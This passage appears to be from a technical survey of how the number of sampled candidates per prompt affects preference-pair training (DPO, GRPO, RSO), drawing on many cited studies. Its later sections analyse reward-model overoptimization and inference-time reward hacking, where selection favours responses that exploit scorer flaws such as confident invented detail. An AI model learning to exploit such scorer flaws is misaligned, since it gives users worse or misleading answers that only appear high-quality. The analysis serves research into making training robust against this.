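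Simpler changes might also work, such as using the candidates that meet all five conditions, writing more prompts, or drawing new candidates from the trained model, but the appendix tests none of these. It also covers only one 8B policy and one number of conditions, both of which affect how often a candidate reaches a threshold. A stronger policy would produce good responses more often and bad ones less often, which could move the plateau in either direction.

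### A similar plateau in mathematics

There appears to be no direct replication with a larger model. The closest parallel, the slightly older *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), describes training Gemma-1.1-it-7B to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. A program checked each final answer, and the researchers paired one random correct attempt with one random incorrect attempt at the same problem. As in the study by Kim and colleagues, a larger N could not make the chosen response any better by the verifier's standard. But each prompt supplied at most one pair, so a larger N could add pairs only by raising the yield.

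The researchers trained for three rounds with a version of DPO for multi-turn conversations, using a fresh third of their 60,000 prompts in each round. They measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on the harder MATH benchmark. The share of prompts covered, which appears to mean the share that supplied a usable pair, comes from the first round.

| N | Prompts covered | GSM8K accuracy | MATH accuracy |
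|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 77.5% | 46.1% |
| 6 | 60% | 82.0% | 49.2% |
| 12 | 83.0% | 83.5% | 51.2% |
| 30 | 92.5% | 83.9% | 51.2% |

Accuracy follows coverage fairly closely. Doubling N from 6 to 12 added another 23% of the prompts and raised accuracy by 1.5 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MATH. Going from 12 to 30 added less than half as many new prompts, and accuracy hardly changed. This is what one would expect if the supply of pairs explains the plateau, which here begins well before 32 candidates.

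The coverage figures also show that the problems differed widely in difficulty. In the first round, 47% of all attempts were correct. If every problem had that success rate, six attempts would include both a success and a failure for about 97% of problems, but only 60% of problems had both.

Coverage may not be the only cause. The researchers checked the model every 50 training steps and usually found the best version between steps 150 and 600. With 32 pairs per step, the model has seen only 4,800 pairs by step 150, while a third of the prompts at 92.5% coverage would supply about 18,500 pairs. So in some rounds the model may have stopped improving before it reached the extra pairs. The source of the candidates also mattered. At N = 30, a third came from the previous round's model. When all 30 came from the current model, MATH accuracy fell to 49.5%, below the result for 12 candidates from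 the mixture.

### Larger groups in reinforcement learning

More recent experiments that vary the number of candidates per prompt and check answers with a program mostly use reinforcement learning. GRPO compares each response's reward with its group's average, so every candidate in a group with both correct and incorrect answers contributes to the update. A larger group also makes the average less noisy, and the model writes new candidates throughout training. Extra candidates can therefore help even when they don't make more prompts usable, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about preference pairs.

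Several of these studies found that gains faded early. *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested groups of 5, 8, 12 and 16 samples on reasoning about images and text. Going from 5 to 8 raised the average score by 1.0%. Compared with 8, groups of 12 scored 0.1% lower and groups of 16 only 0.2% higher. *R³L* (2026) compared groups of 4, 8 and 16 for four training methods, using a 1.5B model on mathematics and agent tasks. Returns diminished for all four methods, and the researchers recommend 8 as a practical choice.

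The plateau can also come much later, even for one of two tasks in the same study. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) gives scores for groups of 8 to 128 samples. On one task, the score rose from 0.53 to 0.63 by 32 samples and then stayed almost level. On the other, it was only 0.31 at 32 samples, rose to 0.65 at 64, and fell to 0.55 at 128, so stopping at 32 would have missed most of the gain. Part of the reward came from a language model acting as judge, so scoring errors may have affected these results.

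Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test in *IsoCompute Playbook*, using 0/1 rewards, three base models and groups of 8 to 2,048 samples. They looked for the group size that gave the best validation score for a given total number of samples. The best size grew with the total and then stopped growing. On problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct initially solved in 30% to 60% of attempts, the best size stopped growing at 512, and groups of 2,048 did no better.

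On problems that the model solved in at most about 6% of attempts, the best group size levelled off earlier, and groups of 512 gave a lower final score. Cheng and colleagues explain that large groups spend much of the budget on problems the model still fails to solve, where it learns little or nothing, while smaller groups leave more of the budget for repeated updates on problems it can solve. Larger groups helped the model solve more of the hard problems at least once in four attempts, so the best group size also depended on the measure of success.

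*BroRL* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why large groups can help. An update can reduce the total probability of correct answers through its effect on responses outside the sample, and this effect shrinks as N grows. In simulations, larger groups gave steadier progress and removed these drops.

Cheng and colleagues nevertheless argue that a plateau is to be expected when the base model and the set of problems stay the same. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the policy that Kim and colleagues used, levelled off or got worse on easier problems at N = 128. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept benefiting from larger groups up to 512 when it had 6,000 training problems, but with only 500 the best size was 256. Groups of 512 then led to overfitting, in which the model improves on its training problems but gets worse on new ones.

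## When a reward model picks the best and worst, more candidates can hurt

With a verifier and fixed thresholds, extra candidates add pairs but don't improve the chosen responses. With max-min selection by a reward model, almost every prompt supplies exactly one pair whatever N is, so a larger N changes only which two responses go into each pair. Xiao and colleagues tested whether the more extreme pairs from a larger N train a better model. They found that gains stopped early and that results then got worse for three of their four policies.

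Two of the policies, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, already followed instructions. The other two started as the base models Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, which the researchers fine-tuned on example conversations. Each policy generated up to 200 responses at temperature 0.8 for each prompt in UltraFeedback, a collection of about 60,000 instructions. The reward model ArmoRM scored the responses. The researchers then trained each policy with DPO for one pass through the pairs and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.

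### Scores from 2 to 400 candidates

Llama-3-8B-Instruct is the only policy with exact published scores at large N, and the only one that Xiao and colleagues tested with 400 candidates. The last column of the table, calculated as $1 - 0.99^N$, gives the chance that the rejected response comes from the lowest-scoring 1% of everything the policy would write for that prompt.

| N | Length-controlled win rate | Chance that the rejected response is in the lowest 1% |
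|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 23.75% | – |
| 2 | 31.86% | 2% |
| 5 | 45.23% | 5% |
| 20 | 46.88% | 18% |
| 60 | 42.98% | 45% |
| 200 | 43.11% | 87% |
| 400 | 42.01% | 98% |

Going from two candidates to five added 13 points, far more than any later step. The other three policies gained between 0.9 and 9 points from the same increase. Beyond five candidates, Xiao and colleagues plot these three policies' scores but don't list them. Llama-3-8B's score fluctuated, Mistral-7B-v0.1's tended to fall, and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2's rose slightly before falling.

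Some of this could be chance. If every comparison on the benchmark's 805 prompts were a clear win or loss, a score near 45% would have a standard error of about 1.75 points, and the difference between two independent scores would have a standard error of about 2.5 points. The real errors are probably smaller, because the judge gives probabilities and all the models answer the same prompts. But training adds more variation. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with the same first author, trained one policy separately on three equal-sized random samples of prompts from the same pool, and the scores ranged from 28.15% to 30.83%. For two other policies, the range was under one point.

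The rise from 5 to 20 candidates could therefore be noise, and so could the fall from 5 to 400. The 4.9-point drop from 20 to 400 is less likely to be noise, although it compares the best and worst results among the runs with five or more candidates. Either way, increasing the number of candidates from 5 to 400 did not improve this policy.

### Seven positions in the reward distribution

A larger N makes both responses in the pair more extreme, so either one could cause the decline. To separate the two effects, Xiao and colleagues drew 200 responses per prompt and calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each prompt's rewards. They then selected seven responses per prompt: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to $\mu - 2\sigma$, $\mu - \sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu + \sigma$ and $\mu + 2\sigma$.

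Any two of the seven can form a pair, with the higher-scoring one as the chosen response, so there are 21 kinds of pair. The researchers built a dataset from each kind and trained each of the four policies on each dataset. None of the 84 resulting models scored below the model it started from. In most cases the best pair combined $\mu + 2\sigma$ with $\mu - 2\sigma$. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this pair gave 48.18%, about three points more than max-min selection with five candidates.

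They repeated 11 of the 21 pairings for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 candidates per prompt, and the results were similar:

| Rejected response | Chosen: maximum | Chosen: $\mu + 2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 42.01% | 39.35% |
| $\mu - 2\sigma$ | 49.09% | 50.71% |
| $\mu - \sigma$ | 48.27% | 48.41% |
| $\mu$ | 48.21% | 46.79% |
| $\mu + \sigma$ | 42.32% | 35.15% |
| $\mu + 2\sigma$ | 28.42% | – |

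(Their own version of this table gives the starting model a score of 16.58%. That figure, like the raw win rate beside it, is identical to a result for Llama-3-8B elsewhere in the paper, so it is probably a copying error, and 23.75% is the right baseline.)

The choice of rejected response clearly affects the score. When the chosen response was the one with the highest reward, rejecting the response at $\mu - 2\sigma$ instead of the one with the lowest reward raised the score by 7 points. When the chosen response was at $\mu + 2\sigma$, the same change raised it by 11. These differences are too large to attribute to the benchmark, and a gap of 5 points also appeared with 200 candidates.

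A small move up the ranking is enough to get this improvement. If rewards are normally distributed, the response at $\mu - 2\sigma$ is roughly the ninth-lowest of 400 candidates, or the fourth- or fifth-lowest of 200.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that putting the rejected response at $\mu - 2\sigma$ is crucial. Their results better support the weaker claim that the rejected response shouldn't come from the very bottom. When the chosen response was the maximum, rejecting an average response scored within a point of rejecting one at $\mu - 2\sigma$. When the chosen response was at $\mu + 2\sigma$, scores fell from 50.71% to 46.79% as the rejected response moved away from $\mu - 2\sigma$, so $\mu - 2\sigma$ may have a modest advantage.

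Pairs with too small a reward gap trained poorly. When the highest-reward response was paired with one at $\mu + 2\sigma$, the training loss hardly fell, which suggests that the policy could not learn to tell the two responses apart.

The researchers also used the pools of 200 to test positions three and four standard deviations below the mean. Pairing the maximum with $\mu - 3\sigma$ gave 44.10% and with $\mu - 4\sigma$ gave 43.61%, against 43.11% for the minimum. They take this as evidence that going beyond two standard deviations brings no benefit. But if rewards are normally distributed, a pool of 200 has none below $\mu - 4\sigma$ more than 99% of the time, and none below $\mu - 3\sigma$ about 76% of the time. In those cases, the response closest to the target is the minimum. The datasets were therefore nearly the same, and the differences in score mostly reflect variation between training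 runs, which by this measure is about half a point to a point, rather than the effect of rewards at those positions.

### Best of N against worst of five

With only a few candidates, a developer can't estimate $\mu$ and $\sigma$ well. Xiao and colleagues therefore propose a simpler rule. The chosen response is the best of all N candidates, and the rejected one is the worst of five picked at random. A larger N then improves the chosen response without making the rejected one more extreme.

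They describe the worst of five responses as an effective proxy for $\mu - 2\sigma$. If rewards are normally distributed, the worst of five is on average only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and it falls below $\mu - 2\sigma$ for just 11% of prompts. It takes about 27 responses for the lowest reward to average two standard deviations below the mean. Choosing the worst of five probably works anyway, because rejected responses at $\mu - \sigma$ and $\mu - 2\sigma$ gave similar results.

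At N = 5, the rule is the same as max-min selection. As N rose to 200, all four policies improved, although the gains sometimes shrank and Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored slightly lower at 200 than at 100. With Skywork as the reward model instead of ArmoRM, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score rose and then levelled off. So the rule avoids the decline seen with max-min selection, but its gains don't continue indefinitely.

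The improvement also seems specific to chat. When Xiao and colleagues ran four academic benchmarks on the Llama-3-8B-Instruct models trained under this rule, scores barely changed with N. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, for example, accuracy was 76.9% with 5 candidates, 75.2% with 20 and 77.3% with 200.

### Is a larger pool worth the cost?

For their main comparison with earlier work, Xiao and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 49.1% with 400 candidates. This figure and the raw win rate reported with it match the results for pairing the maximum with $\mu - 2\sigma$, so they appear to come from that pairing rather than the worst-of-five rule.

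The 49.1% is 3.9 points above the researchers' own result with five candidates, but to get it they had to generate and score about 24 million responses instead of 300,000. Training took the same amount of compute, because each prompt still supplied one pair.

Meng and colleagues had already reported 48.2% for the same policy, trained with DPO on five candidates per prompt scored by ArmoRM. The gain over that result is only 0.9 points, well within the benchmark's error. The two five-candidate results nominally follow the same recipe but differ by 3 points, so details of training and evaluation made nearly as much difference as 395 extra candidates per prompt.

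The comparison within one research group is the fairer test of the selection rule, because everything else stayed the same. For a developer deciding how to spend a budget, the comparison between groups matters more, because someone who can reach 48.2% by tuning a five-candidate recipe may have little left to gain from 400 candidates per prompt.

Xiao and colleagues also used AlpacaEval 2 both to choose their pairing and to report its success. Using the same benchmark for both tends to inflate the result. Arena-Hard, which has harder prompts but also uses a language model as judge, is a partial check. The published DPO model with five candidates scored 35.2% there, max-min selection with 400 scored 34.5%, and the new pairing with 400 scored 37.3%. The order is the same as on AlpacaEval 2, but the decline under max-min selection is much smaller, at 0.7 points.

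The same comparison includes SimPO, a training loss similar to DPO that doesn't use a reference policy. SimPO scored 53.7% on AlpacaEval 2 in the published five-candidate version and 44.6% when Xiao and colleagues trained on max-min pairs from 400 candidates. They report no five-candidate SimPO run of their own, so some of this apparently much steeper decline may come from differences between the two groups' implementations.

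### Why might the lowest-scoring response do harm?

In an appendix, Xiao and colleagues argue that extreme pairs weaken the training signal. They use the expected gap between the highest and lowest rewards, which grows with N, as the reward difference in the loss. The logistic function flattens out for large inputs, so the policy learns little when the gap is large.

This argument mixes up two kinds of reward. The DPO loss contains the policy's own log-probability ratios, $h(y_w)$ and $h(y_l)$, and not the reward model's scores. If $g$ stands for $h(y_w) - h(y_l)$, the strength of the training signal from a pair is the slope of its loss:

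$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial g}\right| = \beta\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta g}}$$

Before training, $g = 0$ for every pair, so the slope is $\beta/2$ whether the reward model's scores for the two responses differ by 1 point or by 100.

A modified version of the argument is that the policy may learn to separate extreme pairs quickly, after which the slope shrinks and the remaining training does little. Consistent with this, the training loss fell lowest on the max-min pairs, and it reached lower values as N rose from 5 to 400. But the 400-candidate results don't fit any explanation based only on the size of the gap. If rewards are normally distributed, the maximum lies about 3 standard deviations above the mean and the minimum about 3 below. Pairing the maximum with $\mu - 2\sigma$ therefore gives the same expected gap as pairing $\mu + 2\sigma$ with the minimum, about 5 standard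 deviations, but the scores were 49.09% for the first pairing and 39.35% for the second.

The researchers also suggest overfitting, because the lowest training loss came with poor benchmark results. But the policy made only one pass through the data, so each pair was new when its loss was computed. A low loss therefore means the policy had learned a distinction that carried over to unseen pairs.

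Perhaps that distinction was real but not very useful. The worst of several hundred responses may be obviously broken, for example by repeating itself or stopping halfway. A policy that learns to avoid such text has learned little about improving an ordinary answer. Errors in the reward model's scores could add to the problem. This is a guess, because Xiao and colleagues don't describe what the lowest-scoring responses look like. Reading a few dozen of them would be a quick way to check.

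The timing of the decline only partly fits this explanation. The share of rejected responses that come from the policy's lowest 1% rises from 18% at N = 20 to 45% at N = 60 and 98% at N = 400. Yet nearly all of the drop in score had happened by N = 60. If the damage were proportional to this share, the score would have kept falling. Either a moderate share is enough to do most of the harm, or noise in the individual scores hides a more gradual decline.

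Training settings may also contribute to the drop in performance. Xiao and colleagues list one learning rate and one value of $\beta$ for each policy, with $\beta = 0.01$ for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so they apparently did not retune these settings for each kind of pair. Pairs that are easy to separate might work better with a larger $\beta$ or fewer training steps. The experiments don't rule out that better settings would recover part of the lost performance.

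### Pairs that differ in the wrong ways

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, developed a measure that bears on the idea of an unhelpful distinction. They assume that some differences between two responses are worth learning, such as one being more accurate, while others are noise, such as a change of tone. Their measure divides a reward gap by the total amount of difference:

$$\mathrm{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_w - r_l) - \tfrac{1}{2}}{e + p + 1}$$

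In this formula, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the reward model's scores for the chosen and rejected responses. The term $e$ is the number of token edits needed to turn one response into the other (tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes), and $p$ is the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities under the starting model. A pair scores highly if the reward model clearly prefers one response although the two are otherwise alike.

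Across a range of training sets, the average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone, −0.51 for edit distance and −0.55 for the log-probability gap. These correlations suggest that the largest reward gap may not make the best pair, because the lowest scorer among hundreds of candidates may differ from the chosen response in many ways that don't matter. However, Huang and Goyal did not test pools of that size, and several of their training sets paired responses from different models, which creates differences in style that a single policy's candidates may not have.

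Huang and Goyal tested a small increase in N, from 5 to 8 candidates per prompt. They considered every possible pair of candidates for a prompt and kept the one with the highest DCRM, instead of pairing the highest and lowest scorers. The increase raised LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's length-controlled win rate from 22.41% to 23.35% and its raw win rate from 17.20% to 17.89%. They describe this as a diminishing return and suspect that drawing from a single model limits how varied the candidates can be.

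That explanation may be right for much larger pools, but it isn't needed to explain this result. If rewards are normally distributed, going from 5 to 8 candidates raises the expected best score by only about a quarter of a standard deviation, so we would expect a small gain even from a policy with unlimited variety. A single increase in the number of candidates also can't show diminishing returns, and a difference of 0.94 points could be noise.

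### Later tests of the rejected and chosen responses

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes an experiment in which a reward model ranked five responses per prompt. With UltraFeedback prompts and the best response as the chosen one, rejecting the worst gave a length-controlled win rate of 36.5%, while rejecting any of the other three gave between 33.6% and 34.5%. These are averages over three training runs, so they deserve more weight than single runs. They show that the worst of five can be a good response to reject. This agrees with the worst-of-five rule and is compatible with the finding in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that the worst of 400 is a bad choice for the rejected response.

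The two studies disagree more on how much the rejected response matters. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, changing the chosen response from the fourth-best to the best raised the score by almost 11 points, from 25.8% to 36.5%, while changing the rejected response moved it by at most 3 points. Based on this and a theoretical analysis, the paper argues that more candidates help mainly by improving the chosen response, and that the choice of rejected response is often less important. This may hold for small pools, but with 400 candidates, changing only the rejected response from the minimum to $\mu - 2\sigma$ changed scores by 7 to 11 points.

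The other half of the proposed rule, using a better chosen response, did not help in a later test on difficult prompts. In their follow-up study, Xiao and colleagues used a different policy, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, with Skywork as the scorer. They defined a prompt as difficult if the policy's responses to it had a low average reward. For the most difficult prompts, they took the chosen response from 20 candidates instead of 5. Two versions of this change scored 33.64% and 33.17% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 34.37% when every prompt had five candidates. The researchers conclude that the policy's capacity limits what it can learn from such prompts. The differences are too small to show that the extra candidates did harm, but any benefit must have been small too.

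Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, found little effect from varying N between 1 and 7. Over several rounds, they sampled new candidates, had a language model rate the responses, and trained on pairs of them. The length-controlled win rate changed by at most 2.1 points, much less than the 13 points that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained when candidates increased from two to five. N probably had little effect because they added an answer from a stronger model to every pool, so even a pool with one candidate from the policy could supply a good chosen response. Leaving out the stronger model's answers lowered the win rate by at least 6 points. The number of usable pairs also changed with N, and each result comes from a single run.

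No one appears to have independently repeated the max-min experiment with hundreds of candidates. Some developers avoid the issue by keeping N small. The recipe in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* uses four candidates, and a pool of that size includes a response from the policy's lowest 1% only about 4% of the time. The recipe also filters the pairs. For helpfulness, the judge grades responses from 1 to 10, and the developers keep a pair only if the best response scores above 6 and beats the worst by at least 2 points, which removes pairs that are too close to learn from.

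## How scoring errors grow with the number of candidates

A candidate can get the highest score because it is good or because the scorer overrated it. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value and so pays too much. Each extra candidate is another chance of a large overestimate. Some scoring errors only reduce the benefit of adding candidates, while others make the selected response worse.

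### Random noise slows the gains

Suppose a candidate's score equals its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed, with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. If the average quality is $\mu$ and the errors average zero, a candidate with score $s$ has an expected quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,(s - \mu)$$

True quality therefore rises by a constant fraction of the rise in score. If quality and error vary equally, the fraction is one half. Between N = 5 and N = 200, the expected best score rises from 1.64 to 3.88 standard deviations of quality above the average, and that candidate's expected true quality rises from 0.82 to 1.94. The overestimate more than doubles, but the response still improves. At every N, this scorer loses 29% of the gain that a perfect scorer would achieve. By symmetry, the true quality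 of the lowest-scoring candidate keeps falling, so max-min pairs remain correctly ordered on average.

Noise on this scale is realistic. If the correlation between score and quality is $\rho$, the scorer ranks a random pair of candidates correctly with probability $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, which is 75% for the correlation of 0.71 here. The reward model that Liu and colleagues trained matched people's choices between summaries 73% of the time, although some of the mismatch must come from inconsistency among the people.

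### A rare flaw can reverse them

Now suppose the scorer is perfect except on the 1% of candidates with a flaw it rewards, such as confident but invented detail. Any flawed candidate outscores all the sound ones, but its true quality is one standard deviation below average. The chance that a pool of N contains at least one flawed candidate is again $1 - 0.99^N$. The table compares this scorer with the noisy one, giving quality in standard deviations above the policy's average.

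| N | Quality of the top scorer, noisy scorer | Chance that the pool contains a flawed candidate | Quality of the top scorer, scorer with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.82 | 5% | 1.06 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 15% | 1.36 |
| 32 | 1.46 | 28% | 1.23 |
| 64 | 1.66 | 47% | 0.76 |
| 200 | 1.94 | 87% | −0.50 |

With the flaw, quality peaks at about 16 candidates. At 200, the selected response is on average worse than one picked at random. Yet this scorer would rank at least 98% of random pairs correctly, because only 2% contain a flawed response. Accuracy on ordinary pairs is therefore a poor predictor of how a reward model will behave with a large pool. The peak depends on how common the flaw is. Half of all pools contain a flawed candidate at N = 69 if the flaw affects 1% of responses, and at N = 693 if it affects 0.1%.

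*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives answer length as an example of how such a flaw can arise. If longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data, the model may learn to score longer answers higher even where extra length no longer helps. Strong selection then yields answers longer than any in that data.

### False passes and mistakes at the bottom

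A verifier can make a similar mistake by passing a wrong answer. If a share $p$ of candidates are correct and pass, and a share $f$ are wrong but also pass, the share of passing candidates that are wrong is

$$\frac{f}{p+f}$$

For a single prompt, the share of passes that are false doesn't depend on N. But as N grows, more of the hard prompts, where correct answers are rare, get at least one pass. Suppose half the prompts have $p = 0.3$ and half have $p = 0.01$, with $f = 0.01$ throughout. About 3% of passes are false on the easy prompts and 50% on the hard ones. If each prompt with a pass supplies one chosen response, picked at random from its passes, about 7% of chosen responses are wrong at N = 4 and 23% at N = 64, because a larger share of them comes from hard prompts.

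Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming. They resampled programs until one passed the unit tests of the HumanEval benchmark, then used a much larger set of tests to find false passes. Weaker models had higher rates of false passes. When wrong programs carried a penalty, the best maximum number of attempts was often below 10, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. For some weak models with a high penalty, the best number was zero. Stroebl and colleagues warn that training data selected this way can contain mislabelled examples. The conditions that Kim and colleagues used are less prone to false passes, because code can count parentheses exactly, whereas unit tests check a program on only some of its possible inputs.

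Scoring errors also affect the rejected response. If a reward model badly underrates 1% of good responses, perhaps because of unusual formatting, one of them will be the lowest scorer in 28% of pools at N = 32. DPO would then train the policy to avoid a good answer. If 1% of candidates were broken text, one would be the rejected response just as often, and such pairs may teach the policy little. If 1% of candidates cause problems at the top of the ranking and another 1% at the bottom, 90% of pairs avoid both problems at N = 5, 52% at N = 32 and only 2% at N = 200.

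### Measurements when the best answer goes to a user

Most measurements of these errors come from selection at use time, where the system shows the highest-scoring answer to a user and doesn't train on it. Gao and colleagues set the standard method. They let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judgement, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then selected answers with a small model and measured quality with the large one. Quality rose and then fell as N grew, following

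$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}}$$

Here $R$ is the gain in quality, $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence for best-of-N, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted for each reward model. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in DPO. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000 and confirmed it at N = 60,000. Independent normal noise cannot make quality fall, so they attribute the decline mainly to reward models failing on responses unlike their training data.

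Under the formula, quality falls slowly after its peak. If the peak is at 32 candidates, about 90% of the peak gain remains at 200, and the gain reaches zero only near 60,000. Results were better with larger reward models and with more training comparisons.

Khalaf and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall with an artificial scoring error. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made a reward model's scores match true quality except among the highest-scoring responses, where a higher score meant lower quality. They also state a theorem that average quality under best-of-N has at most one turning point as N grows. The theorem seems too general because it puts no condition on how quality varies with the score. If quality falls, recovers and falls again at increasingly extreme scores, the average can turn more than once. A developer who finds one peak should be cautious about assuming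 it is the only one.

How fast can the errors grow? Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that, once N is large enough, best-of-N falls short of a better target policy by at most about

$$R_{\max}\,\frac{C \ln(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$$

up to a constant factor. $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, $\varepsilon$ is the scorer's typical error on the policy's ordinary responses, and $C$ is larger when the policy rarely produces the target policy's responses. The first term shrinks as more candidates make a good response likelier. The second grows because selection can make any response up to N times as likely, which can multiply the average squared error by N. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the shortfall really does grow this way. These are worst cases, and with the independent noise described above,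 quality never falls.

Their experiments, which used four reward models to select from 8,192 answers to mathematics problems, show how much the scorer matters. The table gives the relative change in accuracy compared with a single answer, for the smallest reward model, OASST, and the largest, ArmoRM. Their alternative to best-of-N, "cautious selection", picks at random among the answers that score above a cut-off, with weights proportional to how far each score exceeds it.

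| Policy and benchmark | OASST, best-of-N | OASST, cautious selection | ArmoRM, best-of-N | ArmoRM, cautious selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | −20.1% | +10.3% | +102.1% | +91.4% |

With OASST, the weak scorer, taking the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers was worse than taking one at random. With ArmoRM, the same rule doubled Mistral's accuracy on MATH. The cautious method prevented the losses with OASST but gave up some of the gain with ArmoRM. The comparison somewhat favours the cautious method, because Huang and colleagues report it at its best setting but keep N fixed for best-of-N.

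Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, examine how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, $M$, used to train the reward model. In their theoretical model, response qualities are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the improvement cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the divergence from the original policy and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and in this model they provide no information about any others. Since $K$ is about $\ln N - 1$ for best-of-N, the limit stops rising once N passes a value roughly proportional to $M$.

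Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction by using a 70B reward model as the standard of quality and training smaller ones on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They selected from up to 8,192 candidates and recorded the highest quality reached at any N. For the smallest reward model, trained on noise-free comparisons, a curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where M is the number of training comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for $\ln M$ and 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. The peak clearly rises slowly with more comparisons, but the evidence for the exact square-root form is weaker. Real reward models also learn patterns that apply to new responses, which the theory leaves out.

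### Evidence from training on pairs

These results don't transfer directly to preference pairs. Training combines thousands of prompts, so independent errors on different prompts partly cancel out, but a flaw that the scorer rewards on many prompts doesn't, and the policy can learn to produce it more often. The rejected response also affects training, whereas a deployed system discards it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimization in DPO and similar methods. As training moved the policy further, win rates judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell, as Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. This shows that training on pairs can go too far, but the paper varied the amount of training, not the number of candidates per prompt.

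Errors or broken text at the bottom of the ranking would explain the decline that Xiao and colleagues found under max-min selection better than overrated top responses would, though this is a guess. Replacing only the rejected response recovered the lost score, so overrated top responses were probably not the main cause. They also used ArmoRM, which still selected well from 8,192 mathematics answers, although chat may be harder to score.

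### Accepting candidates with a probability

Liu and colleagues argue that taking the top $k$ of N candidates "trusts the reward model too much without any regularization". Their alternative, statistical rejection sampling optimization (RSO), tries to draw responses from the optimal policy in the DPO derivation. It accepts each of the original policy's responses with probability

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

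where $\beta$ is the penalty strength from that derivation, $r$ is the candidate's reward and $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among the candidates not yet accepted. Subtracting $r_{\max}$ makes the largest acceptance probability exactly 1, and the rescaling constant in the optimal policy's formula cancels.

For each prompt, Liu and colleagues drew 64 candidates and scored them. They went through the candidates, accepting each with the probability above, and set the accepted ones aside. They then recalculated $r_{\max}$ and repeated the process until they had accepted eight. They split the eight into four pairs and used the reward model to pick the better response in each.

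With $\beta = 0.5$, the first pass accepts street-party invitation C with 100% probability, A with 25%, E with 9%, D with 5% and B with 0.8%. As $\beta$ approaches zero, each pass accepts only the top scorer, which gives the top-$k$ rule. With a very large $\beta$, each pass accepts everything. Liu and colleagues recommend a small $\beta$ for an accurate reward model and a larger $\beta$ for an unreliable one.

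RSO always accepts the top-scoring candidate, even if it is overrated, but it puts overrated candidates in fewer pairs than max-min selection does. If 1% of candidates have the flaw described earlier, max-min selection from 64 candidates puts one in 47% of pairs, while RSO puts one in about 15%. RSO also usually leaves out the lowest scorers, so the rejected response is less likely to be broken text.

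Liu and colleagues compared several ways of making preference pairs for summarizing Reddit posts. A tournament pairs the responses, then pairs the winners with each other until one response remains. The last column gives the win rate against the reference summaries, as judged by PaLM 2-L, a separate language model.

| Candidates used for pairs | Pairing | Win rate, training reward model | Win rate, PaLM 2-L |
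|---|---|---|---|
| 8 random | Random | 88.6% | 68.5% |
| 8 random | Tournament | 90.7% | 68.6% |
| All 64 | Random | 88.9% | 68.8% |
| All 64 | Tournament | 91.1% | 71.1% |
| 8 accepted from 64 | Random | 92.4% | 71.9% |
| 8 accepted from 64 | Tournament | 93.4% | 71.7% |

Using all 64 candidates in random pairs hardly helped. With PaLM 2-L as the judge, RSO scored about three points higher than random pairs but less than one point higher than a tournament among all 64. Adding a tournament to RSO raised the win rate as judged by the training reward model but not as judged by PaLM 2-L, which may be a mild sign of over-optimization. Human raters also preferred RSO, choosing its summaries 48% of the time, compared with 10% for training on random pairs of the model's own responses and 21% for DPO on existing human-annotated pairs.

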